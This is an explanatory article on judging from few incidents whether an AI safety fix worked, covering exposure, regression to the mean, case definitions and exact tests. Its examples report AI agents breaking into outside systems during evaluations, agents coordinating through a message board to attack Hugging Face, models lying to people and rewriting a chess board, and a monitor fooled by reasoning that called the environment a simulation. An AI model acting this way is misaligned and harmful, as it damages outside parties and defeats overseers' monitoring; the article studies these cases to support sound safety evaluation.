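# Judging whether a safety measure worked from a handful of incidents or deployments

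## Why safety decisions often rest on a few cases

Companies that build and run AI systems keep trying to make them safer by patching a tool, putting a filter in front of a model, retraining it or forbidding some use. Somebody then has to judge whether the change, or *intervention*, reduced harm, usually from only a few counted failures, or *cases*. For example, if a system failed nine times in the month before a fix and three times in the month after it, they have to judge from twelve cases whether the fix worked.

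If a system fails nine times in the month before a fix and three times in the month after, the fix may have worked. The system may also have had fewer users in the second month, or the first month may have been unusually bad. Even if the fix did nothing, the twelve failures could have split nine and three by chance.

### Why the cases stay few

A developer with millions of logged sessions can still have little evidence about severe failures, because they are rare. If a failure occurs once in a million requests, a test of 10,000 requests will miss it 99 times in 100, while a billion requests after release will produce about a thousand failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes this gap between a small beta test, where a model may give only safe responses, and deployment with billions of requests.

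Searching for rare failures before release quickly gets expensive. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts so that a behaviour with a probability of one in 100,000 would turn up about 500 times. This was feasible because they used a very small model and cut its responses off at 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It would be far less practical with an agent that works for ten hours on a single task. A larger sample also does not help when the test lacks the conditions that trigger the failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that testing before deployment cannot anticipate every way a system will fail.

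Somebody also has to find the failures in the logs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Even a thorough search may find very few failures. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which a model had broken into real outside systems. A fourth turned up in transcripts that the first scan had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which software flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found nothing else as severe. That makes four incidents, or seven runs, because one incident consisted of four runs against the same target.

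Changes also tend to reach a whole deployment at once. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, Waymo notified regulators on 10 December of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. An update to a whole fleet is a single change, however many cars receive it, and it leaves no unchanged cars for comparison over the same weeks.

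The remaining before-and-after comparison can settle little, as an earlier round of updates shows. The Austin school district counted nineteen passings in a letter published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Five of them came after 5 November, by which time Waymo had written to say that updates were in place. Whether five is an improvement on the fourteen before depends on how long each period was. The letter gives an average of 1.5 passings a week, which implies about thirteen weeks in all, so the rate fell only if more than about three of those weeks came after 5 November. The NTSB lists further passings on 12 and 14 January, so Waymo's changes had evidently not ended the problem, but they may have made it rarer.

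Developers also replace models quickly. Anthropic's four incidents involved four different models, and when the company published its assessment, it was already testing two newer ones, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A newer model will often replace the old one before a team can collect more cases from it.

Developers also make several changes at once. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company did in the month after it disclosed the first three incidents. It paused evaluations, built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, moved its riskiest test environments to stronger isolation and asked outside testers to adopt new rules. This was a reasonable response to an emergency, but if such incidents stop, nobody will be able to tell from the count alone which measure stopped them.

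### Possibility, rate and effect

People use a handful of cases to support three claims: that a failure is possible, that it happens at a certain rate, and that a change altered the rate.

One case is enough to settle the first claim, provided the record of it is sound. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique of research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) quote a study in which a model hid its insider trading from a manager. The researchers in that study had a single example, which they called an "existence proof", and they rightly drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was in practice. The record is less sound for a well-known story in which GPT-4 tries to hire a worker through the site TaskRabbit and lies to him about being blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the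 browsing, so the case is weaker proof of what the model would do by itself than most retellings suggest.

A rate can't be calculated without a denominator, and even with one, a single case gives a very imprecise estimate. One failure in 1,000 sessions is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 180. The title of *Lessons from a Chimp* refers to an older version of this problem. In the 1970s the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", and many people took this as evidence of language, though nobody had worked out how often such pairs of signs would occur by chance. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted his own chimpanzee's signs and found that the trainers had been prompting the animal without knowing it. The paper also gives a modern example, in which researchers had models play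 chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games and DeepSeek's R1 in 8%, a ninefold difference that would be lost if the result were reported only as "both models can cheat".

Re-running an incident many times gives a failure rate, but only for the rebuilt scenario. Anthropic rebuilt the scenario behind its worst incident and ran it 150 times, and Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. In that scenario, an automated auditor was actively trying to draw out bad behaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in real use. If they arose in one session in a million, the overall rate would be below one in a million.

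The third claim needs the most evidence. Even a useless fix will have one failure before it and none after it half the time. More data can rule out chance, but not other explanations. In the same rebuilt scenario, Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, and with 150 runs chance cannot plausibly explain a drop from 82%. However, the models differ in many ways. Anthropic suspects that changes to its training environments helped, but it could not find a single root cause of the original behaviour. So there is strong evidence that the rate fell in this test, but much weaker evidence that any particular change lowered it.

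### Nine before, three after

The system described earlier failed nine times in the first month and three times after the fix. The effect of the fix is the difference between those three failures and the number that would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that second number, called the *counterfactual*. If the unchanged system would have failed nine times again, the fix prevented six failures. But it prevented only one if the first month was unusually bad and failures would have fallen back to four anyway, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

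Interpreting the counts also requires knowing their *exposure*, the number of opportunities for failure. Nine failures in 10,000 sessions followed by three in 2,000 is a rise in the failure rate, from 0.9 to 1.5 per thousand. The choice of denominator can matter more than any later calculation. Three incidents in Anthropic's first 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million, because the wider search included many transcripts from work where this kind of failure was unlikely. The rest of this example assumes that the two months had equal exposure and the failures were independent of one another.

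*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines a *p-value* as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. Here, one of those assumptions is that the fix did nothing. Each of the twelve failures is then as likely to fall before the change as after it, like a coin toss. Three or fewer fall after it in 299 of the 4,096 possible sequences, so p = 0.073, or 0.146 if equally lopsided splits in the other direction are also counted. By the common convention that p must not exceed 0.05, the improvement is not statistically significant. This does not mean that the fix has a 7.3% chance of being useless, since the calculation assumes that it is useless. The 0.073 is also wrong if the team picked the two months because they looked good side by side.

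A *confidence interval* gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Here the 95% interval for the later failure rate runs from 6% to 134% of the earlier one, so the data fit anything from a 94% drop to a 34% rise. Over many valid uses of the method, about 95% of such intervals contain the true value. Intervals from the standard textbook formula contain it less often when data are scarce. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with known answers and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 data points. If a system passes every item, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

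Comparing two definite hypotheses is often more useful. If the fix halved the failure rate, each failure had a one-in-three chance of falling after it, and the probability of exactly nine failures before the fix and three after is 21%. If the fix did nothing, the probability is 5.4%. The ratio of the two, about 3.9, is the *likelihood ratio*. It favours the hypothesis that the fix halved the rate, but not overwhelmingly. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a short guide for biologists, cites a convention that treats a ratio of 8 as moderately strong evidence and 32 as strong.

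What people should believe after seeing the data depends partly on what they had reason to believe before. The *prior* is the probability given to a hypothesis before seeing the data, and the *posterior* is the probability after. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A team that thought a halving and no effect equally likely should now give the halving a probability of about 80%. If past experience suggested that only one such fix in five works, the same counts bring the probability to about 50%. Two careful people can therefore reasonably disagree about whether a fix worked after seeing the same counts of nine and three.

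### Why "not significant" is weak evidence of failure

A team may see p = 0.073, write "no significant improvement" and conclude that the fix failed. Whether that conclusion is fair depends on the test's *power*, the probability that it will reach significance if an effect of a stated size is real. With twelve failures in all, p falls below 0.05 only if two or fewer come after the fix. That happens 18% of the time if the fix halves the failure rate, and 39% of the time if it cuts the rate by two thirds, the improvement actually observed. To have 80% power to detect a halving, the team would have to wait for between fifty and sixty failures, with all the harm they cause. Even then, as *Replication of null results* notes, a study with 80% power misses a real effect one time in five.

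With twelve failures, the result would be non-significant 82% of the time if the fix halved the failure rate and 98% of the time if it did nothing. Learning only that the result was "not significant" should therefore barely change anyone's view. Reporting only significance discards most of the information in the counts, and the non-significant result slightly favours the fix being useless, whereas the counts favour halving by nearly four to one. The counts still don't establish that the fix worked, because the interval includes a rise in failures.

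Halsey reports that around half of scientific papers wrongly present non-significant results as showing no effect. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* covered 55 studies of how people read these statistics and found such misunderstandings even among those with advanced training. The mistake does more harm when evidence arrives in small pieces, as it usually does with AI incidents. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies of the same hypothesis, each with p = 0.10. None is significant alone, but a standard method of combining them gives p = 0.01. A laboratory that concluded "no effect" after each study would have missed a fairly convincing result.

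### Where the methods come from

Other fields have had to judge changes from small numbers for about a century. Tests that compute probabilities exactly, or that reshuffle the "treated" label among units, owe much to agricultural trials of the 1920s and 1930s, in which a researcher might have only a few plots of land. Road-safety engineers learned to use data from similar junctions to judge whether a new turn lane had made a junction safer when that junction had seen only a few crashes. Reliability engineers worked out what they could conclude about a component from a run without failures. Policy economists developed ways to build a comparison for the one region that passed a law.

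Causal analysis of AI incidents is much newer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for tracing how system design, context and the demands of the task combine to produce a failure. It also lists the activity logs, system documentation and tool information that an investigator needs. Sidhu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that incident analysis "remains nascent in AI safety". They divide it into reconstructing single incidents and looking for patterns across many. Measuring how a fix changed a failure rate falls somewhere between the two, and it needs counting rules that the field has not agreed on. One open problem in their paper is whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or several.

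## Defining the cases and the comparison before counting

AI developers have no agreed rules for counting incidents, so a team that wants to judge a fix has to write its own. It should do so before anyone looks at the counts, because afterwards it is too easy to find a reason why an awkward failure in the second month doesn't belong. The set-up has six steps:

1. Write the case definition: what counts as one failure, how severe it has to be, and whether a blocked attempt counts.
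2. Name the *unit of intervention*, the smallest thing that received or missed the change independently of the others. This may be a deployment, a fleet or a training run. It is rarely a single session.
3. Date the change by the day each unit received it, not the day somebody announced it. If the rollout took two weeks, leave those weeks out of both periods.
4. Find the exposure for each period, from the same source and in the same units.
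5. Record how each case came to light, and when the team switched on each monitor or search that found one.
6. Record why the change happened when it did. A change on a date set months earlier is much easier to judge than one made in response to a spike.

The team should also fix the length of the two periods now, and choose any unchanged deployments that will serve as a comparison.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template that covers both the first and fourth steps: among these subjects, given this opportunity for harm, how many of these events happen per period? For a coding agent, the question might be, "Of the sessions each month in which the agent can write outside its own folder, in how many does it delete a file that nobody asked it to delete?"

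Without a definition this tight, a count is hard to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Two of the 2025 entries covered large groups of users or chatbots rather than single events, so the number of harms behind the entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. A similar database run by the OECD had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

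### One case, four or seven

The four break-ins Anthropic found in its own test transcripts raise the same problem on a smaller scale. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four happened in test environments built by the same outside partner. Each time, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

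These four incidents and seven runs can count as one case, four or seven, depending on which change is being judged. If the change is better network isolation, there is one case, because the failure was in one partner's set of environments. If the change is to training, each training run is a case. Four different models were involved, so there are at most four cases, and fewer if the models inherited the same flaw. Counting all seven runs makes the most sense for a monitor that can stop each run separately. Even then, the four runs that made up one of the incidents are closer to one case than to four. They had the same prompt and attacked the same company, because its name matched that of the fictional target.

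The choice can make the same records look like strong evidence or like none at all. Suppose the next period has equal exposure and no break-ins. By the same coin-toss reasoning as for the nine and three failures, a useless fix would produce a split of seven and none one time in 128, four and none one time in 16, and one and none half the time.

The definition of a case should depend on what the change is supposed to prevent. Anthropic left out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in August. Anthropic explains that the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model then took unauthorised actions. A team judging network isolation can reasonably exclude this incident, because closing an accidental connection would not have prevented it. A team judging a change to the model's training should include it, because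 the model behaved much as it did in the incidents Anthropic counted.

The count also needs a severity threshold. Anthropic's wider search turned up nothing else as severe, which leaves open how many milder cases it found. Counting victims would give yet another total, because in the Mythos 5 incident alone, 15 outside systems installed the malicious software package that the model had uploaded.

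### Twelve hundred agents and one message board

The four runs against one company were alike because they had the same prompt and target. Cases can also be alike because one leads to another, as happened in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. Some of the agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers from the evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how agents that were supposed to be isolated found one another through a shared software repository. One agent set up a message board there. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

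Treating the 1,200 as independent cases gives an estimated 58% chance that such an agent will join an attack. The 95% confidence interval, about 55% to 61%, makes this estimate look very precise.

The agents did not decide independently, so they can't be counted as separate cases. Early on 11 July, agents posted a working way into Hugging Face on the board, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to use it. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. A single agent sent hundreds of assignments, and when Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to it.

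Statisticians allow for this with the *design effect*, which for clusters of equal size is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of cases in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between two cases in the same cluster. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would carry the same information. Even a tiny correlation matters when clusters are large. With ρ = 0.01, the design effect is 13, the 1,200 agents are worth about 92 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 48% to 68%. With ρ = 0.1, they are worth about ten, and the interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

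These values of ρ are only illustrations. Estimating the real value would require data from several boards, because one board gives no information about how much boards differ. Agents had set up another board about five hours earlier that saw far less use, which hints that boards differ a lot. The whole incident is best treated as one case when predicting what the next batch of agents would do. The 1,200 agents still matter for judging how serious the incident was and for studying what happened on the board once it existed.

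In the logs, dependent cases usually occur close together in time, involve the same prompt, account or tool, or refer to one another. When a team finds such links, it should group the linked cases, use the number of groups in its analysis, and report the number of cases in each group separately.

### Regression to the mean

Teams tend to fix things after a bad month, and this can make a useless fix look good. Suppose a system averages four failures a month, the average never changes, and the team acts whenever a month brings eight or more. Chance alone produces about one such month in 20. Those months average 8.7 failures, and the months after them average four, like any other month. The team will see failures fall by 54% on average, and it will see some improvement 96% of the time, because it picked the first month for its high count.

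Driverless-car incidents seem to behave much like this. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, analysed 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database over 128 months. Their model's forecasts return almost immediately to the long-run average after an unusual month. The last month in the data, February 2025, had four incidents after an adjustment for late reports, and the model predicts about 0.8 a month after that. If that forecast held, a safety rule introduced on 1 March would have appeared to cut incidents by 80% even with no effect.

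The same paper may contain a real example. NHTSA published its first policy on automated vehicles in September 2016, and the incident level was 1.17 standard deviations lower in the six months after that than in the six months before. But the earlier six months included a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot and part of the period of increased incident reports that followed, so the level would probably have fallen even without the policy.

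Regression to the mean may be biasing the comparison if incidents peaked just before the change and the decision memo cites that peak. Leaving the month that prompted the change out of the baseline removes most of the bias if the months are independent and the team has a long enough history to replace it. But if the system really had got worse, this discards the evidence. Comparing with unchanged deployments that had an equally bad month avoids the problem, when such deployments exist. Bayesian shrinkage offers a numerical correction.

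### Changes in detection and reporting

Anthropic began its search because of an incident at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) refers to OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) describes the search as a response to it. The first scan missed an incident from January, which came to light only in August. All four incidents were discovered in July and August 2026, which looks like a sudden outbreak, but they happened between January and July. Only the order in which they happened is useful for judging a fix.

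Public databases can make it harder to count and date incidents correctly. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) combines the first three incidents into one entry dated 1 September, after Anthropic had announced its new security measures. Anyone who relied on that entry would count one failure instead of three and place it after the fix.

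Better detection after a change makes the change look worse than it is. Anthropic added blocking monitors after its incidents, so even if the models stay the same, the count of known attempts should go up and the count of break-ins should go down. The case definition therefore has to specify whether blocked attempts count.

A change to the model can also alter detection. When Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors on the transcript of the Mythos 5 break-in, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the activity as harmless. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when the reasoning was removed. Retraining that changed only a model's written reasoning could therefore greatly raise or lower the number of recorded cases, even if the model's actions stayed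 the same.

Changes in press coverage can also distort incident counts based on news reports. In October 2023 the driverless-taxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In the AI Incident Database, Abraham and colleagues found more driverless-car incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, a rise of 0.37 standard deviations, which they attribute to press coverage. California requires companies testing such cars to report every collision, and in those records Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly none. In press-based records, the average delay between a driverless-car incident and its report was 170 days, so a study done six months after a change will miss many of the later incidents and make the change look more effective than it was.

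A team should be wary of comparing counts before and after the change if a new monitor, a new reporting rule or a big news story appeared around the same time, or if mild cases rose but severe ones didn't. If the old logs survive, the best remedy is to run the same detector over both periods. Otherwise, the team can count only failures that would have been noticed in either period, such as crashes with injuries, which leaves fewer cases but makes them comparable.

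### Growth in exposure

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million US conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. That total rose by a factor of about 1.7, but the number of conversations in which people sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million. The share in which chatbots failed in this way therefore fell from 60% to about a third. A team needs both the share and the total, because the share bears on whether the safeguards improved and the total on how many people still need help.

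A count that rises in step with users, sessions or miles suggests growing exposure. Dividing by exposure can correct for this, but the denominator has to cover the same activity as the cases. Abraham and colleagues divide 39 driverless-car incidents by 23.4 million miles to get 1.67 incidents per million miles, but the miles were all driven in California and not all of the incidents happened there. Over the four years covered, the raw count was flat while the rate per mile drifted down. The downward trend has p = 0.27, so it is at most a hint that the cars became safer.

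The kinds of sessions can change as well as their number. If a coding agent gains thousands of new users who only ask it to fix typos, its failure rate per session will fall even if nothing has been fixed. The team can avoid much of this problem by counting only sessions in which the failure could have happened, as in the question about deleted files. Otherwise, it can calculate separate rates for easy and difficult work.

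### Other changes at the same time

Uber suspended its driverless tests within nine days of a fatal crash in March 2018. Abraham and colleagues list the crash and the suspension as separate events but estimate the same effect for each, a fall of 0.68 standard deviations. The estimates must match because both events have the same months before and after them in the monthly data, so those data cannot separate their effects.

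Developers face this problem when they judge training changes. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The one it released lacked some tasks meant to teach the model to respect boundaries, and had new penalties for needless clarifying questions. Any difference between the two versions could come from either change, or from ordinary variation between training runs. To isolate the effect of the tasks, Anthropic later took a copy from midway through training and continued training it with a wider set of boundary tasks. It then scored the result for biased reasoning, which means explaining away evidence to carry on with a task. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. This comparison is much better evidence about the tasks than the original one, although it still rests on one training run on each side.

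Such overlaps are easy to find if the team keeps a log of everything it changed, including changes that had nothing to do with safety. The log should also cover outside events, such as a school holiday or a competitor's outage that brings in new users. When two changes fall in the same period and nobody can repeat the work, the team should judge them together. Sometimes a second metric can separate their effects. Network isolation can stop a model from reaching an outside system, but it should have little effect on how often the model starts trying, whereas retraining can affect both. If attempts per session stay level while break-ins stop, isolation probably explains most of the improvement.

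### What six months on either side can show

The Uber crash and the Cruise suspension come from a list of 17 events that Abraham and colleagues tested. The list contains three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three new deployments. For each event, they compared the average incident level in the six months before with the average in the six months after, using a t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages. They then corrected for having run 17 tests, because each additional test raises the chance of a false alarm. After this correction, none of the 17 differences was significant.

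Abraham and colleagues regard the null result as informative and suggest that companies respond to crashes so quickly that a six-month window contains both the shock and the recovery. This may well be true of Uber, but the design was too weak to test it. The database averages 0.62 driverless-car incidents a month, or fewer than four in six months, and 57% of months have none. Even if an event had stopped every incident for the following six months, a t-test on counts this low would reach p < 0.05 only about four times in ten before the correction. If that event were the only one of the 17 with a real effect, its result would survive the correction less than one time in 20. For the uncorrected test to have 80% power to detect an increase, incidents would have to rise roughly fivefold.

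The directions of the changes do not help much either. Of the eight events that the researchers expected to reduce incidents, three preceded a fall and four preceded a rise. Both useless interventions and effective ones measured this badly would produce this sort of pattern, so the study gives almost no reason to think that the 17 events made no difference.

California's collision reports are a much better measure for the Cruise suspension. Six months at about seven collisions a month makes about 42, compared with almost none afterwards, and the difference is clear without a t-test. But the collisions stopped because Cruise had taken its cars off the road, so the drop doesn't show whether a Cruise car became safer per mile.

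The framework of Mengesha and colleagues is useful here because it separates three factors that a raw count combines:

recorded cases = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

For Cruise, exposure fell to almost nothing, press attention probably raised the share of incidents recorded in the news-based database, and harm per mile is unknown. The same equation applies to a developer's own logs. Suppose recorded failures stay at twelve a month while the number of sessions doubles and a new monitor raises the share of failures found from 40% to 60%. The failure rate per session has then fallen by two thirds, even though the raw count hasn't changed.

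The three numbers are hard to find. Mengesha and colleagues compare trends between two periods partly because a constant bias cancels out, but a safety fix often arrives with new monitoring, which changes the share of incidents recorded. Their chatbot estimate also depends heavily on figures that OpenAI published about its own models, which they used to estimate the improvement per conversation for every company's chatbots. On their reading of those figures, about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025 and about 8% from October. An error in these percentages would not cancel out of the comparison, whereas an error in the number of users largely would. With rough allowances for uncertainty, their model gives a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both rose. In the remaining 32%, the trends are too close to call.

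Comparing whole years also makes it hard to connect an improvement with a particular change. The framework treats a spike followed by a recovery as a steady trend, and it could not show whether an update in August helped. Abraham and colleagues tie their comparisons to dates but have too few incidents around each one. A developer with complete logs can do better than either. It knows its own exposure, can search old sessions again with a new detector, and has the release date of each change, though it may still have only a dozen failures to compare.

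## Exact tests for failures before and after a change

When a team has only a dozen failures, it can use an *exact test*, which calculates the probability of every possible result instead of relying on a large-sample approximation. Fisher's exact test compares failures out of a known number of trials, such as red-team attacks. The conditional binomial test compares events counted over time, such as incidents per month, when nobody can count the occasions on which nothing went wrong.

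### Failures out of a known number of trials

Suppose testers run 20 attacks against an agent before a patch and 20 new attacks of the same kind after it. The old version fails six times and the patched version once. If the patch did nothing, any seven of the 40 runs were equally likely to be the ones that failed. Fisher's test gives the probability that a random choice of seven runs would include at most one patched run.

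Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. With n₁ runs before the change, n₂ after it and m failures in all, the probability that exactly k failures come after the change is

P(k) = C(n₂, k) × C(n₁, m − k) / C(n₁ + n₂, m)

The formula does not include the agent's true failure rate, so the test can be used without knowing it. If both versions fail with the same probability p, every arrangement of seven failures and 33 successes has the same probability, p⁷(1 − p)³³, so p cancels out once the total number of failures is fixed at seven.

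In the example, there are 18,643,560 ways to choose the seven failures. In 77,520 of these, no failures come after the patch, and in 775,200, exactly one does. Together these are 4.6% of the total, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.046. Doubling it to allow for equally surprising results in the other direction gives 0.091.

Fisher's test is *conservative*, meaning that it raises fewer false alarms than its threshold permits. This happens because the p-value can take only a few values when there are few failures. With seven failures in all, the two-sided p-value falls below 0.05 only if all seven come from the same version, which happens 0.8% of the time when the patch has no effect. The total number of failures varies between experiments, and the false-alarm rate averaged over all possible totals is higher. If both versions really fail 20% of the time, it is 2.3%, still less than half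 the nominal 5%. As a result, the test also misses more real improvements.

A common remedy is the *mid-p* value, which includes only half the probability of the observed result. In the example it is (77,520 + 387,600) / 18,643,560, or 0.025, and doubling gives 0.0499. Under the same 20% failure rate, the mid-p test raises a false alarm 4.4% of the time, which is much closer to 5%. But it does not guarantee a rate of 5% or less, and when the failures happen to total seven, the rate is 9.1%. So the same twenty-plus-twenty runs are "significant" by one respectable method and "not significant" by another. A team should choose its method before it sees the counts, and it should not base a decision on this difference.

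In a Bayesian analysis that treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely beforehand, a version with f failures and s successes has a Beta(1 + f, 1 + s) posterior. Comparing the two versions' posteriors gives a 97.8% probability that the patched version has the lower failure rate.

Fisher's one-sided p-value can also be read as the Bayesian probability that the patch made no improvement, under a prior that adds one imaginary failure to the patched version's record and one imaginary success to the old version's. Bowyer and colleagues take this result from a 1969 paper by the statistician Patricia Altham. In the example, this probability is 4.6%. An even-handed prior, which adds one failure and one success to each record, gives 2.2%. The prior implicit in Fisher's test therefore counts slightly against the patch, which matters when there are only seven real failures.

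### The same prompts before and after

Fisher's test assumes that the two sets of runs are independent. If the testers repeat the same 20 prompts on both versions, they should compare the versions prompt by prompt. McNemar's test does this using only the prompts on which one version fails and the other succeeds. If the patch did nothing, either version was equally likely to be the one that failed on each of these prompts.

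Suppose again that the old version fails on six prompts and the new version fails on one. If the new version's failure is on one of those six prompts, five prompts improved and none got worse. The one-sided p-value is (1/2)⁵, or 0.031, and the mid-p value is 0.016. If the new version's failure is on a different prompt, six improved and one got worse, and the values are 0.063 and 0.035. Readers can't distinguish these two cases if a report gives only the totals before and after the change.

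### Events over two periods

Logs often record how many incidents happened, such as nine in one month and three in the next, but not every occasion on which one could have happened. The conditional binomial test can still be used because it needs only the incident count and the exposure in each period.

Let T₁ and T₂ be the exposure before and after the change, and let λ₁ and λ₂ be the failure rates per unit of exposure. If failures happen independently at steady rates, each of the n failures has the following probability of falling in the later period:

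π = λ₂T₂ / (λ₁T₁ + λ₂T₂)

If the change did nothing, λ₁ and λ₂ are equal and cancel out, leaving π = T₂ / (T₁ + T₂), the later period's share of the exposure. The one-sided p-value for a fall is the probability of seeing x or fewer of the n failures in the later period:

p = Σ C(n, k) πᵏ(1 − π)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to x

The coin-toss calculation for nine failures before a fix and three after was this test with equal exposure, so π was one half. The p-value was 0.073, and the mid-p version gives 0.046.

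The test also yields an interval for the rate ratio, R = λ₂ / λ₁. The team finds the lowest and highest values of π that the data do not reject, using a 2.5% threshold at each end, and converts both to rate ratios:

R = π / (1 − π) × T₁ / T₂

For three failures out of twelve, the limits for π are 5.5% and 57.2%. With equal exposure, these correspond to rate ratios of 0.06 and 1.34, the interval of 6% to 134% given earlier.

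When failures are rare, the two tests give nearly the same result. For nine failures in 10,000 sessions and three in another 10,000, Fisher's test also gives a p-value of 0.073. But the choice of test matters when failures are common or when one session can contain several, because Fisher's test counts at most one failure per session.

### Which intervals hold up

An interval's *coverage* is the share of repeated experiments in which it contains the true value. To measure it, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates at random and simulated 200 evaluations for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. When they compared two separate models, the textbook interval's coverage fell far below its target in small samples. The interval derived from Fisher's test always reached the target but was usually wider than necessary. Bayesian intervals came close to the target at every size.

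This experiment somewhat favors the Bayesian method, because the researchers drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. They also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the textbook ones. But a uniform prior can describe severe failures poorly. After 20 clean runs, it still gives an average failure rate of 1 in 22, which would be far too high for an agent that breaks into outside systems once in millions of sessions.

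For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate θ within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is √(θ(1 − θ)/n). Because the standard error is calculated from the candidate rate, the interval still has some width when a system passes every test. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval, used for the limits on π above, guarantees its coverage but tends to be too wide.

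*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for single pass rates. The paper introduces evalstats, a software package that chooses a method automatically. Its choices are based on simulations with 15 to 100 items. Bootstrap intervals are built by resampling the observed data thousands of times, which cannot add failures that a small sample missed. In the simulations, these intervals were overconfident almost everywhere, and on paired pass-or-fail data none of them reached 95% coverage even with 100 items.

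The two papers disagree about paired comparisons. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, while Arawjo found that an interval by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and produced fewer false alarms. That interval adds one imaginary prompt that improved and one that got worse, then applies the usual formula. For the twenty repeated prompts, with five improved and none worse, it gives a fall in the failure rate of between 1 and 44 percentage points. With six improved and one worse, it runs from a 2-point rise to a 48-point fall. It makes sense to prioritize the worst case in safety work because a team cannot choose to be in the average case, so Bonett–Price with the McNemar mid-p test is the better default here. Arawjo has not yet validated the package's intervals for separate groups of runs, and the package reports no statistics below 15 items.

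Arawjo also warns that when a language model judge counts the failures, running a test directly on its verdicts can produce false positives, even if the judge agrees closely with human raters. With pass-or-fail verdicts, closer agreement lowers this risk but doesn't remove it. The proposed remedy is to estimate and correct the judge's errors using a random sample of human labels. When the judge flags only a dozen failures, people can read them all, but they still need to check a sample of the unflagged sessions for failures the judge missed.

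Fisher's test is still a reasonable choice for comparing separate runs before and after a change if wrongly declaring a fix effective would be much worse than missing one that works. Otherwise, a mid-p test or a Bayesian comparison makes better use of the data.

### Dating Waymo's fix

The Waymo school-bus passings from the first section suit the conditional binomial test, because the school district counted passings but not the buses that Waymo's cars stopped for correctly. By 20 November 2025 it had counted 19 passings, five of them after Waymo's letter of 5 November saying that updates were in place (Austin ISD, 2025).

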